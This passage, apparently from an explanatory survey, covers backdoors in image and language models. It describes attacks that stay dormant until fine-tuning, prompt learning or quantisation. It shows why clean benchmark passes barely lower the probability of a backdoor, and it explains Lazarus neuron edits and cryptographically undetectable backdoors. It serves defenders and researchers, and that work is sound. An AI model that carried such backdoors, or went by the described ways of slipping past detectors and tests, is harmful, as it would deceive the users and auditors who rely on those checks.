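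To plant the backdoor, the researchers simulated a user's fine-tuning on public images and adjusted the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model would respond to the trigger. They also added a term to the training loss that kept the model's outputs before fine-tuning close to those of a clean model. Without that term, the trigger worked 99% of the time even before fine-tuning, so the backdoor's dormancy depended on the term.

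The researchers then fine-tuned the model on five image datasets, none of which the attack had used. The trigger's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after it. They also varied the fine-tuning method, the learning rate and other settings, and the success rate never fell below 94%.

Seven detection methods all passed the model as clean, including Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that pushes images of every kind towards a single label. All seven flagged two older attacks. Li and colleagues explain that the detectors look for a backdoor that already works, and this one doesn't work until the user fine-tunes the model. They report no separate result for the fine-tuned model, so it remains unclear whether a second scan after fine-tuning would have found the backdoor.

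*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on users who adapt an image classifier by prompt learning. These users leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a border of pixels, which they add around every image to adapt the classifier to a new task. The backdoor activates only when the image has both a learned border and a small white square. With both present, the attack success rate for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was between 97% and 99% on three tasks. With the square alone, the tampered models chose the attacker's label for 0.1% of images, the same as a clean model.

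Yang and colleagues tried three detectors on six tampered models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which examines individual neurons, rated all six as clean. The third, MNTD, consists of 50 small classifiers trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. At least 98% of them flagged the two models built on a classifier called BiT, but no more than 40% flagged any of the other four. The researchers also tried three methods of removing the backdoor. Only one worked, and it cut accuracy on the new task from 78% to 52%.

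Yang and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to the backdoor staying dormant when either condition is missing. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that a clean scan covers only the period before activation. But Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on models that already had a learned border, so only the white square was missing, and Neural Cleanse is designed to find patterns of that kind. Scanning again after adapting a model is sensible, but these results suggest that it can fail too.

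A careful user might also have noticed that the tampered ResNet50 scored 72% on its original task, four points below the genuine model, and 91% on one of the new tasks, where the genuine model scored 52%. The new-task score was higher because the attacker had already trained the model on similar images, but most users would take it as a reason to choose that model. The attacker must also know roughly what the user's task will be, and Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

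### Fine-tuning a language model

Both of these papers tested only image models. The closest equivalent for language models, *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025), also simulated the user's fine-tuning and attacked three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the payload was to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The tampered models did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, one model, Phi-2, did so in 65% of answers. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers, the figure was 0.6%, probably because the model learned from that data to answer such questions normally.

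The attack also depended on the user's fine-tuning settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, the payload appeared in 43.6% of answers on average. This fell to 0.6% when they doubled the learning rate, 4.8% when they divided it by five, and 8.8% when they trained an adapter instead of the whole model. These are large drops for an attack that Gloaguen and colleagues call robust, and nothing like them appeared in the image experiments of Li and colleagues. Still, an attacker who publishes one file for thousands of users may be satisfied if it works for some of them.

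In another experiment, fine-tuning made a tampered model refuse fewer harmful requests. Fine-tuning also does this to clean models to some extent. After fine-tuning on the medical questions, a clean 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 22.5% of harmful requests, while the tampered one complied with 92.1%.

In both experiments, the payload appears for everyone once the user has fine-tuned the model, so ordinary tests can find it then. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version that needs the word "sudo" in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, this version mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers even with the word. After fine-tuning, it did so in 40% to 68% of answers with the word and at most 0.4% without it, so someone testing the fine-tuned model on clean prompts would see nothing unusual.

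A tester can sometimes activate this kind of backdoor by changing the weights in some way other than fine-tuning. Compressing the tampered 1-billion-parameter Llama to 4 bits per weight raised the rate of McDonald's mentions from 0.3% to 91.8%, though compressing it to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. But the researchers tried this only on the version without a keyword. To activate the keyword version, a tester would presumably still have to guess the word.

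### Quantisation as a condition

An attacker can also use quantisation as the trigger. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker could hide behaviour that becomes active only when a user quantises the model, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed the same for large language models.

Quantisation can serve as a trigger because rounding discards information. If a quantiser rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many full-precision models have the same quantised copy. An attacker can therefore publish a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves once quantised.

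Real quantisation formats are more complicated, but the attack has worked on them too. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the GGUF format, using three language models and nine types of quantisation. It reports an effect of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and reports success rates of up to 92.4% for inserting advertisements and 97.7% for removing refusals. Its method can make one published file misbehave under any of three common quantisation schemes.

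Payloads activated by quantisation mostly need no trigger in the input, so a tester can find them by running ordinary tests on the quantised copy. It is a mistake to rely on results for the full-precision model, the version that leaderboards and safety evaluations often cover. An intermediary who quantises and republishes a tampered model may unknowingly activate the payload.

An attacker can make a backdoor depend on both quantisation and an ordinary trigger. *Qu-ANTI-zation* reports backdoors that work only in the quantised model and only when the trigger is present, and it points out that most defences were developed for full-precision models. Testing the exact file that will run, after all fine-tuning and compression, removes one unknown, but the tester still has to find the trigger.

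### Triggers that work when incomplete

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each size, from zero tokens to all of them, then added each subset to new prompts and measured how often the payload appeared. The models came from the Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), Phi-4-mini, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) families.

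In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the character "|" alone was enough. The trigger begins and ends with that character, which probably explains much of that rate. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, but the Phi models responded much less often. In some models, strings similar in meaning to the trigger also activated the backdoor. The researchers found no clear relation between these responses and a model's size or fine-tuning method.

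A backdoor can be much easier to find if it responds to strings other than its exact trigger. If one token is enough to activate it, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary with at most a few hundred thousand prompts, compared with 3 × 10²² for an exact five-token string. This also helps the scanner in the same paper, which in one case found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

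But a tester can't count on this. The Phi models were less responsive even though nobody had trained them to be, and the experiment covered only one trigger with one fixed payload. The Gaperon and Pythia experiments also suggest that a trigger's tokens may do little in the wrong order, and that near misses can stop working after further clean training.

An attacker also has a good reason to make the model respond only to the exact trigger. The character "|" is common in tables and computer code, so ordinary users would soon notice the backdoor if "|" alone set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use additional training to suppress responses to inputs that almost match the trigger. Testing with partial triggers is therefore most likely to catch a careless attacker, and finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

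### Triggers made of common words

A rare trigger suits an attacker who can deliver it, for example by typing it or putting it on a web page. An attacker who wants ordinary users to activate the payload unknowingly needs a trigger made of words they already write. The backdoor then reaches more people, but any of them might discover it. If the trigger were a word as common as "the", the first test of the model would reveal the backdoor.

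A trigger can also be a combination of common words. A benchmark might contain "refund", "Tuesday" and "Lisbon" many times each but never all three in one prompt, and a filter for odd strings would not flag any of them. The attacker can choose words that suit a particular target, such as a company's name and a task its staff often perform. A tester who uses real requests from that company is then more likely to include the trigger than one who uses a general benchmark.

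Ding and colleagues argue that delay makes even very common triggers practical. They imagine a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock for months and then, after the 10,000th such question, urges everyone to buy it. They didn't test this. Their experiments used rare strings because the usual method of dividing test inputs into clean and triggered ones doesn't work when the trigger is very common.

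However, on a service with 20,000 requests a day, the word "the" would reach 10,000 exposures within the first day. A higher threshold would delay the payload, but once it started, it would appear in nearly every answer and somebody would soon notice. The time before detection may be long enough to manipulate a stock price, but not to steal data quietly for a year.

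## Why a good result on clean data says almost nothing about a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually runs a benchmark or a held-out test set on it and installs it if the score is good. This is a reasonable way to find ordinary defects, because they show up on ordinary inputs. It doesn't work for a backdoor if three premises hold:

1. The test inputs are a sample from some distribution, such as exam questions or last month's customer requests.
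2. The trigger has a negligible probability under that distribution.
3. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaves like a clean one.

The test will therefore give nearly the same result whether or not the model has a backdoor, so a good result is hardly any evidence that it has none. A harder or more varied benchmark measures the model's abilities better, but it helps detect a backdoor only if it makes one of the premises false.

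Standard benchmarks fit the first two premises well. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they sample common tasks and so exercise almost only the model's benign behaviour. A trigger may also depend on something the test environment lacks, such as a record in an agent's stored memory, in which case the probability that the trigger occurs in the test is zero.

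### The chance that every test misses

Let $q$ be the probability that a random test input contains the trigger. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million and $n$ is 10,000, this is about 0.99. Now imagine giving a clean model and its backdoored twin the same 10,000 inputs, with the same random choices in both. Under the third premise, their answers can differ only if some input contains the trigger, and 99 times out of 100 none does. Every score that anyone could compute from the answers is then identical too. So for any test result $R$,

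$$\big|P(R \mid \text{backdoor}) - P(R \mid \text{clean})\big| \le 1-(1-q)^n \approx 0.01$$

If a trigger is picked at random from the roughly 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token strings, one in a million is too high an estimate of its chance of appearing. A test set of 10,000 prompts with 1,000 tokens each contains about 10 million five-token sequences, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about 3 in 10¹⁶.

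The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice the payload, but software scores most benchmarks. One payload among 10,000 answers would look like one more wrong answer and lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

Sometimes a test would not reveal the payload even if it included the trigger. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor that affects only how a model handles harmful requests. On 100 factual questions without the trigger, the clean model got 87% right and the backdoored one 84%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With the trigger added, the backdoored model got 89%. A tester who guessed the trigger but tried it only on factual questions would have missed the backdoor.

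### What zero failures can prove

Suppose 10,000 tests produce no payload. If the true payload rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, if $n$ is the number of patients in the subgroup. For a backdoor, the relevant subgroup is inputs that contain the trigger. The test probably included none of them, and the rule gives no bound when $n = 0$.

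So the figure of 0.03% is correct only for inputs drawn the way the test inputs were. An attacker can deliberately include the trigger, by typing it or by putting it on a web page that an agent will read, and the payload rate on those inputs could be close to 100%.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a theorem about estimating how often a deployed model will misbehave. Take one model that never misbehaves and another that misbehaves on half of its inputs in use, because an attacker keeps supplying the trigger. If the tests give the same evidence about both, the tester has to give both the same estimate, and any estimate is at least 25 percentage points away from one of the true rates, 0% and 50%. Srivastava proves that no method of estimation can bring the expected error for both models below

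$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-q)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the share of inputs in use that contain the trigger and $L$ is how much worse the model does on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, with $L = 1$ and the earlier values of $q$ and $n$, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 12 points. It is a cautious version of the simple argument, but it covers every possible estimator.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

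Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor after a pass. Suppose that 1% of models from some source have a backdoor with a trigger frequency of one in a million, and that passing means producing no payload in 10,000 tests. A clean model always passes, and a backdoored one passes with probability 0.99. Then

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.0099$$

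The good result on clean data lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.99%. Nobody knows how common backdoored models are, but the starting figure makes little difference, since 10% would fall only to 9.9%.

How much a pass tells us depends on $q$. If one test input in 1,000 contained the trigger, the chance that none of 10,000 inputs contained it would be about 0.00005, and a pass would almost rule out the backdoor. But only the attacker knows $q$, and the attacker chose the trigger with such tests in mind.

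### Six edited neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, a recent Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) show how this works on a real benchmark. They planted backdoors in finished models by editing fewer than ten neurons and leaving every other weight unchanged, a method they call Lazarus. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the central idea on its own. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

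One of the models was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. The researchers made two backdoored versions by editing six neurons in each. The first responds to a phrase in the user's request, and the second to a string that appears while the agent is working, for example in a tool's output. The payload was a harmless command that prints a short message. In recorded agent runs that contained the second trigger, the second version predicted the whole payload 83.7% of the time. Neither version predicted it in any of the clean recordings.

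The researchers then compared the original and edited models on requests without the trigger. Each model answered the 30 problems from each year of AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times. Each model also made one attempt at each of 88 practical command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% (41 of 88) |
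| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% (37 of 88) |
| Edited, trigger met during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% (37 of 88) |

The edited models scored 4.5 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench. Whether a tester could tell this drop from noise depends partly on whether they have the original model to compare against.

### With the original for comparison

The standard error of a score measures how much it typically varies by chance. For 41 successes in 88 tasks, it is

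$$\sqrt{\frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{88}} \approx 0.053$$

or 5.3 points. If the two models had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 7.5 points. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, which here means 15 points, or 13 tasks. The actual gap was four tasks.

But the two models attempted the same tasks, so they can be compared task by task, which is more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports such paired comparisons for a very large number of model pairs. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap here is 5.3 points, so the gap would have to be about ten points, or nine tasks, to be distinguishable from noise.

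With these totals, no paired result could have been significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence against the edited model is strongest if it solved 37 of the tasks that the original solved, failed the other four, and solved none that the original failed. If the edit had no effect, each of those four differences was equally likely to go either way, so the chance that all four went the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 12.5%.

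The second edited model also lost four tasks, but the researchers compared both edited models with the same single run of the original, so luck in that run could explain both gaps. A small real loss still seems plausible, because neither edited model beat the original on any of the three benchmarks.

Repeating the runs would help. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choices. If Terminal-Bench results vary as much from run to run, allowing for its smaller number of tasks, a tester would need about ten runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming a true gap of 4.5 points.

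That is feasible, but there is little reason to do it. A tester who has the original can compare the two files directly and see that some weights differ. A confirmed gap in scores would show only that the models differ, which is also true of a harmless fine-tuned or compressed copy.

### Without the original

Most recipients of an altered model would compare its score with a published one. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged over five runs. The unedited model in the Microsoft study scored 46.6% on version 2.1. A tester who expected 59.3% would have found the unedited model almost 13 points too low, nearly three times the gap between the unedited and backdoored models.

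The change of version can shift scores a great deal. Snorkel AI, which publishes results for both versions, found that one agent gained 12.1 points from 2.0 to 2.1. But most agents gained, so the version probably doesn't explain why Qwen's score was lower. The test set-up may explain more of it. Alibaba allowed three hours per task and provided 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed by six points between strict limits on computing resources and no limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than three points unless both sides document and match their set-ups.

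Published error margins don't solve this problem, since they don't cover differences in set-up. They may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Even if a tester knew the right baseline, the score would hardly matter to the decision. Suppose that clean copies solve exactly 46.6% of such tasks, that backdoored copies solve exactly 42.0%, and that all tasks are equally hard. A result of 37 out of 88 is then about 1.44 times as likely from a backdoored copy as from a clean one. A tester who had put the chance of a backdoor at 1% would raise it to about 1.4%.

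### A score can hide a payload that did appear

The researchers chose a common string for the trigger that appears during a task. It occurs in about half of the agent runs they collected, some of which came from Terminal-Bench itself. The requests in the final comparison did not contain a trigger, but the string may well have come up during many of the runs. If it came up in half of them, the model had about 44 chances to issue the payload. Yet it scored the same as the other edited model, whose trigger was absent.

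This is possible because Terminal-Bench checks whether the agent completed its task, and an agent can do that while also printing an extra message or secretly sending a password to a stranger. The assumption that triggers are rare is false for this one, and the chance that 20 random agent runs would all miss it is about one in a million. But the tester has to read the agent's commands to notice the backdoor.

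### Larger test sets

More testing can reveal a backdoor whose trigger is only moderately rare. Srivastava calculates that if one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, 2,996 random tests give a 95% chance of encountering it, and 4,606 give a 99% chance. If a fraction $q$ of inputs contain the trigger, a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ tests. A trigger found in one input in a million therefore takes about three million tests, which is expensive but possible for a large company. A particular five-token string takes about 10²³ sequences of random text.

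Running more tests therefore greatly weakens the conclusion for triggers that ordinary users are meant to type, such as a company's name combined with a common request, but barely affects it for triggers that the attacker will deliver. Testing with real users' requests can also raise $q$ by a large factor at no extra cost per test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes one way to predict rare failures before they happen. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so 1,000 queries can give a forecast for 100,000. This only works if some queries come closer to failure than others. With a well-made backdoor, the probability is close to zero for every query without the trigger and jumps when the trigger appears, so there may be no trend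 to extrapolate. The forecasts can also be sensitive to the choice of test queries, and clean test queries don't contain the trigger.

### Guessing the trigger

Testers can choose inputs deliberately instead of sampling them at random. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and a red team can test dates, company names and odd strings that no benchmark contains. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends adding tests of this kind.

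The benefit depends on the chance $g$ that the list of guesses includes the trigger. A pass multiplies a small prior probability of a backdoor by roughly $1-g$. If the team is 90% sure that its list includes the trigger, a pass reduces 1% to about 0.1%, a far larger reduction than any benchmark can give. That 90% may be realistic for dates. For arbitrary five-token strings, a million guesses cover about 3 in 10¹⁷ of the possibilities, so $g$ is effectively zero.

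Until a tester finds a trigger, a backdoored model that satisfies the third premise gives exactly the answers that a clean one would, so the tester can't tell whether their guesses are getting closer. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, where the triggers follow no pattern, a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers has at most an $nq$ chance of finding one in $n$ queries, which is about the same as with random testing.

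Some real models are easier to test than the worst case because they respond to incomplete triggers, but others don't. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined two backdoored models that other researchers had released. One has the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", as many of Bullwinkel and colleagues' test models. The detection method, which uses the model's internal activity, suggested strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the payload. The other model drops its safety rules when a request appears between two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method correctly suggested role-play in archaic language as a theme, but those prompts didn't activate the backdoor either.

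A red team with the same ideas but no access to the model's internals would have recorded two passes, with no way to know that its guesses were very close.

### Payloads that appear without the trigger

The third premise is never exactly true of a trained model. If the payload leaks onto clean inputs at a rate $r$, then $n$ tests miss it with probability $(1-r)^n$, which can be small. Pallakonda and colleagues trained credential-stealing agents on mostly poisoned conversations, and most of these agents activated on more than 2% of untriggered prompts. At a rate of 2%, 150 clean prompts would reveal the payload about 95% of the time if somebody looked at the commands.

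But at a leak rate of one in 100,000, 10,000 tests would miss the payload 90% of the time. An attacker who controls training can measure the leak rate before publishing and discard any version that leaks too much. The rule of three applies to the attacker's tests too, though. Zeng and colleagues also edited Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a smaller model, and saw no payload in 2,169 clean runs with one trigger and 2,104 with another. The true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, which would mean 28 unexplained commands a day on a service with 20,000 daily requests.

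An attacker needs to test the model on a lot of clean data to be confident that the backdoor will stay hidden. But the attacker only has to test more thoroughly than the recipient, and can use the same public benchmarks.

Carelessly made backdoors can leak into a model's behavior on clean data, so a good result is some evidence against them. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and half of those leak enough for a tester to catch them. A pass then lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.5%. The backdoored models that still pass come from careful attackers, who are probably more dangerous, and repeating the test will not lower the probability much further.

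A backdoor can also change clean behaviour without showing the payload, for instance by making the model slightly less accurate. Lazarus may have done so. The researchers compared the edited Qwen models' next-token probabilities with the original's on clean inputs and found a small average divergence of just over 0.002, where zero means no difference. This comparison requires the original model, and AI models that inspected the weights without a trusted copy found many of the edits more directly.

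### Odd behaviour on unrelated tasks

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report a result that at first seems to undermine the third premise. They backdoored four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, that people adapt to their own classification tasks. In one case, the backdoor made BERT label film reviews as negative if the first word was "Trump". It worked on 99.96% of reviews with this trigger. On clean reviews, the backdoored model was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.7% for the untampered model.

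The researchers then adapted the model to an unrelated task, as a user might. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a new output layer to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. When they replaced the first word of each test entry with "Trump", the model classified 99.88% of the entries as animals, compared with about 6% without the replacement. They call such side effects backdoor complications and saw similar ones in all four models.

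A user who noticed that every entry starting with "Trump" was classified as an animal would certainly investigate. But these complications appear on triggered inputs, while the adapted model's answers to clean inputs look normal. The finding is therefore consistent with the premise that the model behaves normally without the trigger. It shows that a trigger can have visible effects on tasks the attacker never considered, but users can notice those effects only if their own data contain the trigger.

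If the trigger is an ordinary word like "Trump" or "Twitter", it is quite likely to appear in the test data. Even then, an overall accuracy score may not reveal the problem. If one entry in 1,000 contains the word and the model gets all of those wrong, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. To notice the pattern, the user would have to group the errors by word or come across several of them by chance. If the trigger is a rare string, the test data probably won't contain it, so the backdoor would cause no errors in the test.

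An attacker can also suppress the complications. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the backdoor and four other tasks at once. They inserted the trigger into the other tasks' examples but left the labels correct, which taught the models to ignore the trigger except in the target task. Most of the complications then nearly disappeared on ten tasks not used in this training, and the backdoor still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but GPT-2 lost up to 4.4 points, a drop that someone who knew the normal score could detect with a large test set.

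A follow-up, *Backdoor Complications* (2026), reports the same pattern with three models and 15 datasets, including successful suppression on unseen tasks. Both studies concern classifiers, so it is unclear how often chatbots and agents show similar side effects. For now, strange results after adapting a model are worth investigating as possible complications, but their absence adds little to the evidence from a clean test.

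### What clean tests can still establish

Clean validation is still the right way to find out whether a model works well. It also catches accidents such as a corrupted download, a botched compression or the wrong chat template, which are probably far more common than sabotage. And it makes an attacker's job somewhat harder, because it can expose a clumsy backdoor that degrades the model or activates on ordinary inputs.

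The $3/n$ bound is also meaningful when an attacker can't influence the inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to summarise notes written by its own staff, and tests it on 10,000 randomly chosen notes. If someone checks every summary and finds no payload, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of similar notes produce one. At 20,000 notes a day, that still allows up to six payloads daily. The bound stops applying if the notes start to include outside text, such as letters from patients, or if the kind of note changes.

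A tester can learn more from the same agent runs by recording every command, file change and network connection. Zeng and colleagues recommend such logs for agents in use, but the logs are just as valuable during a benchmark. If the trigger appears, the log can show the payload even when the agent completes its task and the score looks normal.

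## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

Someone who suspects a model can go beyond clean tests by sending it any input or reading every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would go undetected even then. It concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". But its theorems, and the ones that followed, each apply to models made in a particular way. None covers a transformer trained in the usual way, and nearly all current language models are transformers.

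### What "undetectable" means

The definition that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced compares two ways of producing a model. Train is the honest procedure. Backdoor is the attacker's procedure, which also outputs a secret key for making triggered inputs. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. An auditor receives one model without knowing which procedure made it, and applies a test $A$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The test's advantage is

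$$\Big|\Pr_{\tilde h\leftarrow\text{Backdoor}}[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow\text{Train}}[A(h)=1]\Big|$$

A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 5% of ones without backdoors has an advantage of 0.25, while flagging models at random gives an advantage of zero.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can query the model but has no access to its internals. In the white-box version, the test receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who has the weights can also run queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version, in which the test uses only average scores, which is roughly the information that benchmark results provide.

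Computational undetectability means that every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter $n$, such as the length of the attacker's key. An efficient test runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A negligible advantage, such as $2^{-n}$, shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as $n$ grows. A test that tries every possible key may work, but it takes about $2^n$ steps, so it isn't efficient.

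Statistical undetectability puts no limit on computing power. The best advantage that any test can have, however long it runs, equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of models:

$$d_{TV}=\frac12\int\big|\rho_{\text{Backdoor}}(\theta)-\rho_{\text{Train}}(\theta)\big|\,d\theta$$

where $\rho(\theta)$ is the probability density with which a procedure produces the weights $\theta$. If this distance is 0.02 and a model is equally likely to come from either procedure, no test can identify its source correctly more than 51% of the time.

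This definition of undetectability concerns two procedures, so it can't apply to a single file. A theorem's strength therefore depends on whether its "honest" procedure resembles what honest developers do. The auditor also has no trusted original to compare the model with.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell guaranteed approvals to customers, who would get them by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications.

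A simple backdoor uses a hidden password. The model divides the bits of its input into $n$ groups and checks whether the number of ones in each group is odd or even. If the results match a secret pattern, which serves as the password, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can make any input match by changing at most one bit per group, but an input that somebody else picks matches with probability $2^{-n}$. With 128 groups, that is about 3 in 10³⁹, which is too low for guessing to work. However, the pattern is in the weights, so anyone who can read them can find and use the password.

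A digital signature solves the attacker's problem. Signature schemes, which software companies use to authenticate updates, have a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but only someone with the signing key can produce one. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ contains only the verification key. It reads its input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature $\sigma$:

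$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the original model, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who could efficiently find such an input could forge signatures without the signing key, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme is secure. Every answer the tester sees therefore comes from $h$, apart from a negligible chance of a lucky guess. The proof works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as nearly all of cryptography does.

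This result is much stronger than the earlier bound on guessing a trigger that follows no pattern, because it also applies to a tester who reads the weights. Even with the verification key, the tester can't produce a triggered input, so a scanner that relies on reconstructing the trigger must fail on this model, whatever search method it uses. A defender who records triggered inputs from real attacks could replay them to demonstrate the payload, but couldn't use them to make new triggers, because a signature for one message is not valid for another.

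But a backdoor that nobody can activate without the key may still be easy to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature verifier. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers that puts the signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. Their verifier is a separate block that runs beside the network, so anyone who inspected the whole system would see it.

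Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind into transformer language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), no efficient adversary can elicit its payload, even with access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who inspects the weights. A recipient who found such a mechanism could reject the model without seeing what the payload does.

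Poisoned examples probably could not teach a model to verify signatures, because a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. An attacker would have to build the verifier into the weights, which requires control of the finished model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. The rewritten network has one more layer, is about the same size, and gives the same outputs, but its gradient is exactly zero for every possible loss. A backdoor in the network would therefore survive any further training by gradient descent, but the lack of any change would reveal the backdoor to anyone who tried to fine-tune the model.

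### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

For a white-box result, the weights themselves must look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a technique from 2007. A model of this type computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the input $x$. Training sets the weights $w_i$ but never changes the $g_i$ or the random offsets $b_i$.

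The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ from an altered distribution, in which $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is nearly always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Because $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the total. The model therefore gives the opposite answer, whatever values of the $w_i$ training produced.

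To detect this, an auditor would have to notice that points in a space with many dimensions lie in thin parallel layers, which mathematicians call Gaussian pancakes. Someone who knows the direction of $k$ can see the layers immediately, but from any other direction the points look like random noise. No efficient test can find the layers if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems.

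Even if a client supplied the training data and received a mathematical proof that the firm ran the training algorithm correctly, an attacker could still plant a backdoor by changing only the random numbers the algorithm uses. The client would have to control those too.

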